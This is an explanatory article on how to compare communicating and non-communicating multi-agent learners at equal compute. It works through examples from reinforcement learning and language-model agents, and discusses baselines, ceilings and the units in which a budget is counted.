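# Does learned communication help agents cooperate? How to compare communicating and non-communicating agents on a fixed compute budget

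## What is learned communication, and when can it help?

Learned communication is the exchange of messages between artificial agents that learn during training what to send and how to respond. In some systems, the symbols start with no meaning, and the agents have to agree on what they mean. In others, the agents already share a language such as English and have to learn what is worth sending and when. Learned communication is part of multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in the same environment.

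*Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024) traces research on learned communication to Lewis's signalling game, which predates the technology. In the game, a speaker describes an object and a listener must pick it out from several. The paper dates the upsurge of work with reinforcement learning to 2016–2018. Much of that work studies, for their own sake, the codes that agents invent and compares them with human language. A more practical question is whether communication improves a team's performance enough to justify the computation it uses. A channel is any means by which one agent's message reaches another. The test is whether a team with a channel does its task better than a team that used the same amount of computation without one.

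### Policies, rewards and partial views

An agent is a program that receives observations and picks actions. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it has observed so far. An episode is one attempt at the task, ending in success, failure or a time limit, and the reward is a number that scores what happened. In reinforcement learning, the agent starts with a poor policy, plays many episodes, and adjusts its policy to favour the actions that preceded high reward, without being told which action was right. The policy is usually a neural network, so adjusting it means changing the network's weights.

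*Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) gives an example in which two robots on a grid have to meet as soon as possible. Each robot knows its own coordinates but cannot see the other, and it sometimes stays in place when it tries to move. Every action slightly reduces the reward, so the robots score higher if they meet sooner. Each robot has a local policy, which chooses its moves based on the sequence of locations it has observed. The two local policies make up the joint policy, which the reward depends on.

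Researchers call such a problem a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It consists of a set of possible states of the world, a set of actions for each agent, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, one reward for the whole team, and a private observation for each agent. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the shared reward makes the problem cooperative, and that each agent must act on its own information because its observations are private.

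Agents that share a reward still need a reason to communicate. Zaiem and Bennequin (2019), in *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, find that reason in partial observation and illustrate it with a riddle. One hundred prisoners sit in separate cells. Each day the warden picks one at random, possibly a repeat, and takes them to a room with a light bulb and a switch. A prisoner in the room may announce that everyone has now visited it. All the prisoners go free if this is true and die if it is false. No prisoner knows who else has visited, but together they have all the information they need. They can communicate only through the bulb, which carries one bit because it is either on or off. They would not need the bulb if they could all watch the room.

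### Symbols and vectors: the work of 2016

Two 2016 papers set the pattern for agents that use neural networks to learn both to act and to communicate. They differ in what passes through the communication channel.

In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) had agents send discrete symbols, in most of their tasks a single bit per step. They turned the prisoners' riddle into a game with three or four agents, with a reward of 1 for a true announcement and −1 for a false one. Their simpler method, reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), treats sending a message as another action and learns it by trial and error. This is hard because the sender must learn a message code, the relation between what it knows and what it sends, while the receiver learns to interpret it. A useful message brings no reward until the receiver interprets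 it correctly, and without a reward the sender learns to stop sending it. Random exploration rarely produces a useful message and the correct interpretation at the same time. The space to explore is also enormous. By their formula, each agent in the four-prisoner game has 4 to the power of 88,572 possible policies.

The second method, differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL), partly avoids this difficulty. During training, the sender's network passes a real number directly into the receiver's network. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing how each weight contributed to an error, can then run from the receiver's error back through the channel and into the sender. The sender learns which way to change its message, which is far more than it could learn from a reward alone. After training, the system rounds the number to a bit.

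With three prisoners, all the communicating methods reached an optimal policy within 5,000 episodes and clearly beat agents without a channel. With four, DIAL did best when all agents shared one network. RIAL with a separate network for each agent did no better than agents without a channel.

*Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus, 2016) introduces CommNet, a system whose messages stay continuous at test time too. Each agent's network turns its observation into a vector (a list of numbers). The agent then receives the average of the other agents' vectors and combines it with its own. The agents may repeat this exchange before acting. The whole team is effectively one large network, so backpropagation can train all of it, including the messages.

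Their simplest test was a lever game. The game draws five agents at random from a pool of 500, and each must pull one of five levers at the same time. The reward is proportional to the number of different levers pulled, and each agent sees only its own identity number. After reinforcement learning, CommNet agents covered 0.94 of the levers on average, while agents without a channel covered 0.59. A second game put cars at a road junction, each able to see only the cells next to it. Messages cut the share of episodes with a collision from 20.6% to 2.2% with the simplest network, and from 9.4% to 1.6% with a network that has memory. The advantage grew as the cars' field of vision shrank. On a harder road layout, however, agents that communicated with discrete symbols failed in 28.2% of episodes and agents without a channel in 26.9%, a difference much smaller than the variation between training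 runs.

Later methods kept these two kinds of message and also let agents learn when to send them and to whom. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (2022) describes systems in which each agent learns a gate that controls whether it sends a message, and others in which the agents learn a graph of who communicates with whom.

### Agents that already share a language

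Large language models learn from huge amounts of human text, so they do not need to invent a signal for "left" or "forty-two". In *s³* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026), a team consists of several copies of one small language model. Each copy has a tool for sending text to one teammate or to all of them, and another for reading what has arrived. There are no roles or turns, and the whole team receives a single reward. In one task, each agent holds a private number, and some agent must submit the complete list in ascending order. Training changed the agents' habits of using words, while the meanings of the words stayed the same. Early in training, about half of the teams had a member that never sent its number. By the end, about 80% of teams had settled into a routine of one broadcast per agent.

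Training can also shape the content of messages. In *Bridging Blind Spots With Words* (2026), reinforcement learning teaches speakers what to tell a listener within a stated limit of 60 words. Training included no hard penalty on length, and speakers in four of the eight training variants went far over the limit.

Language models already have communicative habits before any such training. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026) had groups of five agents work on the same problems with a message board they were not instructed to use. Groups running Argon posted about 29 messages per run. Groups running Fable or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash posted about five, although the three models performed nearly equally in isolation.

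Agents can share a language without sharing a code. Two English speakers, for example, can agree on what "red" means but disagree on what a partner intends by mentioning it. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) attributes most of the coordination failures it observed to mismatched assumptions, in which each agent treated its own convention as the natural one and assumed its partner had done the same. Some systems bypass words and pass internal vectors from one language model to another. *Beyond tokens* (2026) relates these systems to CommNet, with the difference that they start from representations the models already have.

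### What exactly to measure

Communicating agents, in what follows, are agents that both train and take their test with a working channel. Non-communicating agents do both without one. Let B be the compute budget, the amount of computation each condition may use, in some stated unit such as operations or tokens. Let J be a team's expected score on test episodes that played no part in its training. The score can be the mean reward or the accuracy, which is the share of episodes in which the team solves the task. The effect of the channel at budget B is then

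Δ(B) = E[J of communicating agents trained within B] − E[J of non-communicating agents trained within B]

The E stands for an average over training runs, since runs of the same method from different random starts can end with different policies.

Δ(B) differs from the value of the channel to ideal agents, which is the score of the best possible joint policy with the channel minus the score of the best one without it. This ideal value doesn't depend on learning. Goldman and Zilberstein analyse the ideal case and allow messages to carry a penalty, but their agents can always send a null message with no penalty. Ideal agents with a channel can therefore behave exactly as if they had none, so the channel's value to them is never negative.

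Δ(B) has no such floor, because a channel gives learners more to explore. In the prisoners' riddle, the one-bit message doubles an agent's options from two to four, and the budget may run out before sender and receiver have settled on a code. With four prisoners, DIAL's success shows that the channel was useful, so the failure of separately trained RIAL agents is an example of this problem. A result near zero can mean either that messages don't help with the task or that the agents did not learn to use them. Telling these apart requires knowing the ideal value.

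### A worked example with four objects

We can calculate the ideal value for Lewis's game in a few lines. A speaker sees which of four equally likely objects is the target, and a listener who doesn't see this must name the target. The team succeeds if the listener is right.

Without a message, the listener can do no better than name the same object every time, which is right in 1/4 of episodes. If the speaker can send one bit, the listener can name at most two different objects, because its guess depends only on the message. Each object is the target in 1/4 of episodes, so the best accuracy is 1/2. The agents reach this if the speaker sends 0 for a cup or a ball and 1 for a key or a shoe, and the listener answers "cup" to 0 and "key" to 1. Two bits allow four messages, one per object, so accuracy can reach 1. Random guessing cannot beat these figures, because a random policy is a mixture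 of fixed policies and does no better than the best of them.

The speaker has not changed in the other rows of this table, only what the listener can see.

| What the listener sees | Best accuracy, no message | One bit | Two bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the target | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| The target's colour (two objects are red, two blue) | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| The target itself | 1 | 1 | 1 |

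In the middle row, one bit can raise the score by 1/2, twice as much as in the top row, and a second bit adds nothing. In the bottom row, a channel of any size adds nothing, so even frequent, accurate messages about the target would not change the score.

These values assume ideal agents, and learners can fall short of them even in so small a game. There are 24 equally good ways to pair four messages with four objects. If the speaker uses one of them and the listener decodes with another picked at random, the listener is right in 1/4 of episodes on average, the same as with no channel. The agents can also get stuck indefinitely without communicating. If the speaker sends the same message for every object, the listener has no reason to attend to messages, and while the listener ignores them, the speaker gains nothing by varying them.

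Learned codes can be highly arbitrary. In *From Grunts to Grammar*, Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of agents from scratch with a vocabulary of four symbols. Partners that had trained together succeeded in 98.7% of test episodes, but an agent paired with a copy of itself succeeded in only 6.5%, because each agent had learned to understand its partner's code but not its own.

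### Conventions and watching as substitutes for messages

Agents can coordinate without a channel if they can settle on a plan in advance. If the lever game always used the same five agents, training could assign each one a different lever, and a channel would add nothing. Sukhbaatar and colleagues prevented this by drawing the five players from a pool of 500. With only five levers, any fixed assignment gives many agents in the pool the same lever, and some of them can end up in the same game.

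An action that a partner can see may also serve as a message. Goldman and Zilberstein call this indirect communication. Players rely on it in the card game Hanabi, where they see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a limited number of hints. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) points out that a player's choice of move always carries information. Trained agents develop such meanings on their own. Zaiem and Bennequin describe a pair of agents in which the hint "red" or "yellow" strongly prompted the partner to use its newest card, although the rules give the hint no such meaning. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) calls these regularities conventions and measures how much more often players succeed with them than would be predicted without them.

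Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues measured how well seeing a partner substitutes for exchanging messages. In their game, two agents move around a small grid that holds two items. Each agent can see the score of only one item, and both must pick up the higher-scoring item at the same moment. The researchers tested on episodes in which both scores were high, so that neither agent could infer the answer from its own item. Agents that could exchange symbols but not see each other succeeded in 85% of episodes, compared with 60% for agents that could only see each other and 40% for agents that could do neither. Seeing the partner thus recovered 20 of the 45 points lost without the channel. An experimenter who removes the channel but leaves the agents visible to each other removes only part of the communication, and will measure a smaller effect than if the agents were also hidden from each other.

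### Working out the ceilings first

Before training any agents, an experimenter can compare the best score any team could reach in the task with and without the channel. The difference is the most that messages can add to a well-trained team's score. If it is zero, no experiment is needed. If it is small, the experiment will need many training runs to detect it.

In the lever game, the best plan without messages is to spread the 500 agents evenly over the five levers, so that five randomly drawn agents cover about 0.67 of them on average. Agents that pull levers at random do almost exactly as well. After reinforcement learning, the non-communicating agents of Sukhbaatar and colleagues scored 0.59, which is worse than random play, and the communicating agents scored 0.94. The gain of 0.35 is larger than the 0.33 that ideal agents would get from the channel. The messages helped, since agents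 cannot average 0.94 without them, but about 0.08 of the gain is there only because the non-communicating agents learned the task badly.

In the number-sorting task of Jha and colleagues, agents that can't exchange messages have almost no chance of success. If all integers from 1 to 99 are equally likely, four silent agents guessing one another's numbers have less than one chance in 40,000 of producing the right list, so any real success must come from communication. With messages, the highest achievable success rate depends on how reliable the exchange is. If each transfer of a number succeeds with probability q, a given agent in a team of N obtains all the others' numbers with probability q^(N−1). For q = 0.9, that is 0.73 with four agents and 0.21 with sixteen.

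In their other task, each agent searches for the exit in its own copy of a maze of rooms, and any agent can succeed alone. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of N independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. For p = 0.3 this gives 0.76 with four agents and 0.997 with sixteen, so the most that messages could add shrinks from 24 percentage points to less than one. The possible gain could be slightly smaller still, because silent agents might learn to start at different doors and do better than independent ones.

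Most realistic tasks are too complicated for an exact calculation, but bounds are often available. Foerster and colleagues divided all their scores by the best score that agents with access to the true state could achieve, since a channel can at most reveal that state. *TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) took a similar approach to legal, financial, medical and software problems, splitting the decisive facts among language-model agents. It first checked that one model holding all the facts could solve each problem at least once, and that no single participant could solve it from its own share. These checks show that the problems are solvable and require communication, but not how often a perfect team would succeed. Across eight models, success was on average 22.9 percentage points lower when the facts were spread over a team than when one model held them all. Better communication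 could recover much of that loss.

The case in the bottom row of the four-object table also occurs in practice. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), every agent in a programming team had a tool for messaging any other. Teams built on the two more capable models scored the same with or without the tool, within noise, while teams built on the weakest model scored between 4.4 and 7.1 points lower with it. Most messages were status reports from workers to a lead agent, which received each worker's outcome anyway.

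## Which agents without communication are the right comparison?

Δ(B) compares communicating agents with agents trained and tested without a channel. Experimenters also use other comparison agents, and the same communicating team can look far better than one of them but hardly better than another. Six types of comparison agent are common.

| Comparison agents | What the comparison shows | Role |
|---|---|---|
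| Agents retrained with the channel removed | What the team gains from having a channel | Measures the benefit |
| Agents trained with random messages | What the content of the messages is worth | Measures the benefit, if the agents learn to ignore the noise |
| Trained communicators muted at test | How far the finished policy relies on messages | Measures reliance |
| Independent agents scored as best-of-N | Whether the team beats N separate attempts | Floor |
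| One agent that holds all the information | What splitting the information costs | Ceiling |
| Agents given perfect messages by an oracle | How far learned messages fall short of ideal ones | Ceiling |

### Agents that never had a channel

The most direct comparison is with the same agents trained without the channel. Abdel-Aziz, Elbamby and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning for Navigation via Structured State Abstraction*, with two agents looking for a goal on a 15-by-15 grid. Each agent sees an 8-by-8 area around itself and can broadcast one of 1,024 symbols at every step. Agents trained without the channel took longer to reach the goal and earned less reward. They had a full course of training to find other ways of searching, so the difference shows what the channel adds beyond those methods.

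Muting agents that trained with a channel saves a training run, but it can exaggerate the benefit of communication because those agents never had to learn to cooperate without one. Muting is better suited to testing how well a trained team would cope with a broken link. Abdel-Aziz and colleagues also tested their trained communicators while erasing symbols at random, and found the loss of performance acceptable even with half of the symbols erased.

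One recent experiment falls between retraining and muting. In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026), two or four agents control different joints of one simulated robot. The agents earn reward by making the robot run and incur a cost when it exceeds a speed limit. They learn a world model, a simulator built from recorded episodes, and improve their policies by practising inside it. Each message contains a teammate's previous action and part of its internal state.

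In the runs labelled "no comm.", the agents receive no messages while they choose actions in real episodes. However, all the agents still exchange messages while the world model trains and in the simulated episodes used to improve the policy. The table gives the mean reward after a million steps, with the standard deviation over three training runs.

| Robot | Acting with messages | Acting without messages |
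|---|---|---|
| Ant, two agents | 1,836 ± 678 | 1,491 ± 80 |
| Ant, four agents | 1,574 ± 304 | 1,657 ± 162 |
| HalfCheetah, two agents | 2,527 ± 229 | 982 ± 1,303 |

On HalfCheetah, removing messages reduced reward by 61%. The policy had been trained with messages, so the drop reflects both the missing information and the unfamiliar inputs. The result is also very noisy, with a standard deviation larger than the mean, and the team without messages averaged a cost of 64.4 against a limit of 25. On the four-agent Ant, the team scored slightly higher without messages.

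Shmueli and Shperberg say that they did not train a world model without communication. Their comparison shows whether a team that learned with a channel can act without it. Estimating Δ(B) would take another set of runs, with no messages in the world model, the simulated practice or the real episodes.

### Keeping everything else the same

A comparison measures the effect of the channel only if the agents differ in nothing else. *Reinforcement Learning of Communication in a Mesh of Small Language Models* (Turkcan, 2026) includes a simple example without learning, in which three hand-written controllers run the traffic lights at sixteen simulated junctions. One uses fixed timings, one adapts to the queues at its own junction, and one adapts in the same way but also exchanges messages between neighbouring junctions. In simulations with a blocked street, the average delay per person was 157.0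 seconds with fixed timings, 118.1 with adaptation and 116.9 with adaptation and messages. The controller with messages saves 40.1 seconds compared with fixed timings, but adaptation alone saves 38.9 seconds, so the messages account for only 1.2 seconds.

Communicating and non-communicating teams should have the same number of agents, because extra agents bring extra attempts and extra views of the environment even without messages. They should also have the same reward, because it affects how agents learn to use the tools they have. In the number-sorting task of Jha and colleagues, teams of four with a shared reward succeeded 93% of the time. Teams with the same messaging tools succeeded only 13% of the time when each agent was rewarded only for submitting a correct list itself. Sharing its own number helps only an agent's teammates, so these agents learned not to share it. If communicating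 agents had a shared reward and silent agents had individual ones, the reward could account for much of the difference in their results.

Agents can also pool what they learn, which is easy to confuse with communicating. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) compares four communication modes for agents that hunt prey, keeping the reward and evaluation the same. The modes include one in which agents exchange nothing, one in which they broadcast their observations, and one in which they broadcast their policy parameters and each agent averages its own with those it receives. Teammates can learn where the prey is now from broadcast observations, while averaging parameters spreads one agent's improvement to the others but gives them no information about the current episode. If the communicating agents share one network, the non-communicating agents should share one too.

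The architecture is harder to match, because a network built for messages has an input that silent agents don't need. Consider one unit in the network's first layer. It computes

a = w·o + v·m + b

where o is the agent's observation, m is the incoming message, w and v are weights, and b is a constant that the network learns. Backpropagation changes v by an amount proportional to m. The experimenter can treat the unused input in several ways:

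- Setting m to zero makes v irrelevant. It adds nothing to a, and the error never changes it.
- Setting m to a fixed non-zero value turns v·m into a second learned constant, which can slightly change the speed of learning.
- Filling m with random numbers adds noise to a. If the entries are independent with mean zero and variance σ², the noise has variance σ²|v|², and it persists until training shrinks v.
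- Deleting the input leaves a smaller network. Many standard methods choose the initial size of weights from the number of inputs, so w may start at a different scale.

*HiComm* (Zhao, Jha and colleagues, 2026) uses zeros as the messages for its silent agents, which keeps the architecture the same and adds no noise. Random messages better match the kind of input that communicating agents receive, removing only its meaning, but agents may use much of a limited compute budget learning to ignore them. If agents with random messages do worse than agents with zeros, the difference comes from the noise, and counting it as a benefit of communication would be a mistake.

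With language models, the equivalent of an unused input is a messaging tool that reaches nobody, or a prompt that describes teammates who never answer. Jha and colleagues removed both the tools and the text about them from their silent teams, but the model those teams started from was less well matched. Before reinforcement learning on the maze task, they trained the model to imitate scripted explorers that announced which branch they were taking and turned back from branches a teammate had reported empty. The silent teams started from this same model, with habits that depended on messages they could no longer send or receive. Agents trained alone were first trained on demonstrations without messages.

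### When learning a language helps silent agents

Communicating agents often receive extra training in producing or interpreting messages, and this training can improve their behaviour even if they send nothing. *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that separates the effect of this training from the effect of the messages themselves. Four agents hunt two prey on an 18-by-18 grid, and each sees only the 5-by-5 area around it. An oracle, which is a set of hand-written rules, turns any observation into a short description such as "Prey North".

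In the full method, LAMARL, agents learn to describe their observations in language and to match descriptions with observations. Training on these tasks also adjusts the observation encoder, the part of the network that processes what the agent sees before the policy picks an action. Language training can therefore change how an agent moves even if no other agent receives its descriptions. The researchers compared six variants, training each seven times.

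| Variant | Learns the language? | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| LAMARL | Yes | The agent's own descriptions |
| Lang+Oracle | Yes | The oracle's descriptions |
| Lang+No Comm | Yes | None |
| No Lang+Oracle | No | The oracle's descriptions |
| Observations | No | Raw observations |
| No Comm | No | None |

Agents that learned the language but sent nothing did better than silent agents that had not learned it. Among agents that sent the oracle's descriptions, those that had learned the language also did better. A comparison of LAMARL with No Comm therefore credits communication with a gain that partly comes from language training. Writing J for the score of each variant, we can split the total gain in two:

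J(LAMARL) − J(No Comm) = [J(Lang+No Comm) − J(No Comm)] + [J(LAMARL) − J(Lang+No Comm)]

The first bracket is the effect of learning the language, and the second is the effect of sending messages once the agents know it. Both effects were positive. Lang+No Comm is therefore the right comparison for measuring the effect of the channel, although it gets more training than a plain silent agent.

Toquebiau and colleagues left Lang+No Comm out of a wider comparison over five tasks, so LAMARL's lead over No Comm there mixes the two effects. They did include agents that exchange learned vectors and have no language modules. These agents match No Comm more closely, and they also generally outperformed it.

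A message loss can also act on the channel alone. Zhao and colleagues built a system in which an agent asks a teammate for a specific part of the teammate's observation. They train the module that chooses these requests on both the reward and a loss that steers it towards information the teammate has and the agent lacks. This loss adjusts only the communication module, so it would not help a silent agent. Their results show the combined benefit of the channel and the extra loss, and agents that learned to communicate from reward alone might gain less.

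### Best-of-N

In tasks where any one agent can succeed, a group has an advantage over a single agent without exchanging a word. Best-of-N scoring counts the group as successful if any of its N members succeeds. If the members work independently and each succeeds with probability p, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, which gives the formula already used for the maze task:

P(best-of-N) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

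For p = 0.35 and N = 4, the probability that all four agents fail is 0.65⁴ ≈ 0.18, so the group succeeds about 82% of the time. A communicating team of four must therefore beat 82%, not the 35% success rate of a single agent. A team that scores 70% doubles the single-agent rate but would do better if its members worked separately.

The formula assumes that each agent has the same chance on every problem. But some problems are hard for every copy of a model, so the copies tend to fail together. If p varies from problem to problem, the correct figure is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^N over problems. This average is never higher than the figure calculated from the average p, because extra attempts add little on easy problems and nothing on problems that no copy can solve. In every row of the next table, a single agent succeeds 35% of the time on average.

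| One agent's chance of success | Best-of-four |
|---|---|
| 35% on every problem | 82% |
| 60% on half the problems, 10% on the rest | 66% |
| 70% on half the problems, 0% on the rest | 50% |
| 100% on 35% of the problems, 0% on the rest | 35% |

An experimenter who knew only the average would use 82% as the baseline in all four cases. In the third case, a team scoring 60% would then seem to fail, although it beats four independent agents by ten points. It is safer to run N copies on every test problem and count the problems that at least one copy solves, as Jha and colleagues did.

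Their maze shows how such shared failures arise. Every agent sees the doors of a room listed in the same order, and agents with similar habits open the same door first. Silent teams succeeded less often when the exit lay behind the second door at the first junction, and much less often when it lay behind the third. Communicating teams did about equally well wherever the exit was, because the agents claimed different branches.

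Suppose a maze has three branches, the exit is equally likely to be in each, and each agent has time to search only one. Four agents that all take the first branch succeed 1/3 of the time. Four agents that each pick a branch at random succeed with probability 1 − (2/3)⁴, or about 80%. Four agents that can agree on who goes where always succeed. The gain from communication is therefore about 67 percentage points compared with the first group and about 20 compared with the second.

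The simplified maze also shows why independently trained agents can be a weaker comparison than a silent team. An agent that trains alone finds the exit 1/3 of the time whichever door it favours, so it has no reason to vary its choice. A silent team with a shared reward does, because the team scores higher when its members spread out. Best-of-N with independently trained agents is therefore a minimum baseline. A team that beats it may do so because of the shared reward, training together or its messages, and only a comparison with a silent team trained with the same reward can separate these explanations. The result can depend heavily on which comparison is used. In the experiments of Jha and colleagues, removing messages lowered the maze teams' performance by 19 percentage points, but their advantage over best-of-four was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

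Best-of-N also assumes that the group can recognise a success. This is easy in a maze, where reaching the exit ends the episode, but a group answering a mathematics question must choose one answer without knowing which is right. Silent agents can vote, using simpler or more sophisticated rules. Turkcan had 32 copies of a small language model propose solutions and compared four ways of reaching an answer from the same proposals. In the versions with messages, the most confident agent broadcasts a hint, and unsure agents revise their solutions before the vote. The table gives the accuracy of three models, the smallest on school mathematics and the other two on harder competition problems.

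| How the group reaches its answer | 0.8 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.568 | 0.378 | 0.492 |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 0.655 | 0.417 | 0.590 |
| Weighted vote after untrained messages | 0.680 | 0.450 | 0.660 |
| Weighted vote after trained messages | 0.705 | 0.463 | 0.722 |

For the smallest model, trained messages raise accuracy by 0.137 over a majority vote, but 0.087 of that comes from weighting the votes, which requires no discussion. Training the agents to communicate adds 0.025 over untrained messages for this model, and 0.013 and 0.062 for the two larger ones. These comparisons don't fully isolate the effect of the messages, because unsure agents get a second attempt only in the versions with messages, and training improves their revisions as well as the hints. A version in which unsure agents revise without a hint would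 measure the effect of the second attempt alone.

### Ceilings: full information and perfect messages

One agent that holds all the information shows how well a team could do if communication were perfect. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gives the theoretical argument. Let Y be the correct answer, C all the available information, and M the messages that a team derives from C. Then

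I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Processing information cannot add to what it reveals about the answer. An agent holding C could also write the team's messages itself and apply the team's decision rule to them, which would give the same accuracy. The best possible single agent therefore does at least as well as the team.

The argument covers tasks that end in an answer, but not tasks where a team can be in four places at once. For those, the equivalent upper bound is a team of the same size in which every agent sees what all the others see. The argument also holds for ideal agents, whereas real ones may use complete information badly.

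When a single agent does well, comparing it with a team helps locate the cause of the team's failure. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026), the language model GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% of mazes when it had the whole maze, but teams that exchanged unrestricted messages almost never succeeded. The model could solve the mazes, so the difficulty lay in the exchange. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) combines controls of this kind with an audit of the messages, to distinguish information that never reached an agent from information the agent received but failed to use.

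A single agent that has learned its task poorly sets too low an upper bound on how well a communicating team can do. An early example is *Learning to cooperate* (Kajić, Aygün and Precup, 2020), in which a sender sees a goal on a 5-by-5 grid and sends one message to a receiver, which has to walk there. *Learning to cooperate* compares these teams with a single agent that can see the goal, and with a receiver whose sender chooses messages at random. The receiver that gets random messages provides a proper lower bound, because it can do no better than visit every possible location.

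The communicating teams performed about as well as the single agent, and a pair of one sender and one receiver often learned faster. A message about the goal cannot be worth more than seeing the goal, so the faster learning must have another explanation. Kajić and colleagues selected runs with the best learning and exploration rates from about 180,000 experiments, but they did not extensively tune network settings such as the number of hidden units. They reported that the single agent seemed to suffer more from this. The comparison was adequate for studying the codes that agents invent, which was their purpose, but measuring the benefit of communication would require a single agent tuned as carefully as the team.

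Full information can also be harder to learn from than a good summary. In the hunting task of Toquebiau and colleagues, agents that broadcast raw observations did worse than every variant that sent descriptions in language, even though raw observations leave nothing out. The researchers attribute this to the lack of compression. Oracle messages are already compressed, because they contain only what the designer considers useful. LAMARL agents performed about as well as agents that had learned the same language and sent the oracle's messages, so better descriptions would have gained them little. But an oracle's messages are ideal only within its vocabulary, and this oracle could describe where prey was but could not propose a plan for catching it.

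With both a floor and a ceiling, researchers can report the share of the gap that communication closes:

(J of communicating agents − J of the floor) / (J of the ceiling − J of the floor)

This share depends on how well the silent agents learned. Zhao and colleagues tested their method with two learning algorithms, IPPO and MAPPO, on a simulated computer network in which six learning agents attack and fixed defenders respond. Both algorithms train a critic, a neural network that estimates future reward during training. The critic uses only one agent's information in IPPO and the whole team's in MAPPO.

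| Algorithm | No messages | With HiComm | Every agent sees all observations | Gain | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 1,436 | 1,527 | 1,763 | 91 | 28% |
| MAPPO | 990 | 1,941 | 2,110 | 951 | 85% |

With MAPPO, communicating agents scored 951 points more than silent ones, a result that Zhao and colleagues consider the clearest demonstration of their method on this task. Almost half of that gain is due to a weaker baseline, because silent agents trained with MAPPO scored 446 points less than those trained with IPPO. The 951-point gain is the right figure for someone who is committed to MAPPO and wants to know what a channel would add. Someone free to choose the algorithm would compare the best communicating team with the best silent one, which gives a gain of 505 points.

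## What must be equal when the compute budget is fixed?

Δ(B) compares two teams at the same compute budget B, so its value depends on how the experimenter measures B. Communicating agents use more computation per step because they compose messages and process the ones they receive. The experimenter therefore has to choose between giving both teams the same number of training steps, which lets the communicating team use more computation, and giving both the same amount of computation, which means the communicating team trains for fewer steps.

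### Seven units for a budget

| Unit held equal | What it leaves out | Condition it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Environment steps | The extra work of a step with messages | Communicating |
| Agent trajectories | The length and cost of each trajectory | Whichever has the costlier trajectories, usually communicating |
| Gradient updates | The amount of experience behind each update | Whichever collects more experience per update |
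| Arithmetic operations | Time spent waiting for messages | Communicating, slightly |
| Processor hours | Differences in hardware and in the quality of the code | Non-communicating, whose agents never wait for each other |
| Generated tokens | The cost of reading messages | Communicating |
| Tokens read | The cost of writing | Non-communicating, who spend none of the allowance on messages |

Environment steps are easy to count, but the compute each step takes varies between learning algorithms as well as between teams. Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, compared nine algorithms on 25 tasks. Some were on-policy algorithms, which learn from fresh episodes and then discard them, and others were off-policy algorithms, which train repeatedly on stored episodes. They gave the on-policy algorithms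 ten times as many steps, for example 20 million instead of two million in two of the environments. They considered this fair because on-policy algorithms need more experience but are not generally slower if the simulator is reasonably fast. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) also gives on-policy methods more steps, for much the same reason.

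A rough count of operations supports this choice. Passing one observation through a network takes about 2 operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, and backpropagation takes about 4 more. Choosing an action takes only the first 2, while training on that step takes all 6 each time. An algorithm that trains on each step once uses about 8 operations per weight, and one that trains on it ten times uses about 62, nearly eight times as many. The allowance is more generous to IPPO and MAPPO, which are on-policy but train on each batch several times before discarding it.

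The number of agent trajectories matters when the teams differ in size. A team of four produces four trajectories per episode, so with equal episodes it would get four times the experience of an agent training alone. Jha and colleagues avoided this by matching the number of trajectories per update, along with the number of tokens each agent could generate. When two teams are the same size, matching episodes also matches trajectories.

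Training runs with the same number of updates can use different amounts of experience. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) compares two training methods at checkpoints where their numbers of interactions differ by less than 1%. At that point in one pair of runs on a simulated online shop, the first method had made 250 updates and the second 200. At an equal number of updates, the second would have had roughly a quarter more experience. In one pair of runs on household tasks, the first method instead used slightly more experience per update.

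Operations and processor hours can also rank methods differently. *Structured Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Decision-Making* (2025) introduces a method that often learns in fewer episodes than PPO, a standard algorithm, but needs more computation for each one. A comparison over equal episodes therefore favours the new method, while one over equal running time favours PPO. A useful channel may also reduce the number of episodes needed but add computation to each. Processor hours have the advantage of including everything that occupies the machine, such as the simulator and idle agents waiting for a reply, but they are hard to interpret unless the experimenter also reports the hardware.

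Longer episodes make it harder to measure how much compute goes into messages. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which trains teams of language-model agents on a collective reward, reports communication compute per hour of running time. The average episode lengthened from 1.3 to 2.5 hours over training, so total communication compute would have grown even if the agents had kept communicating at the same rate. But the hourly figure also rises when more agents work at once.

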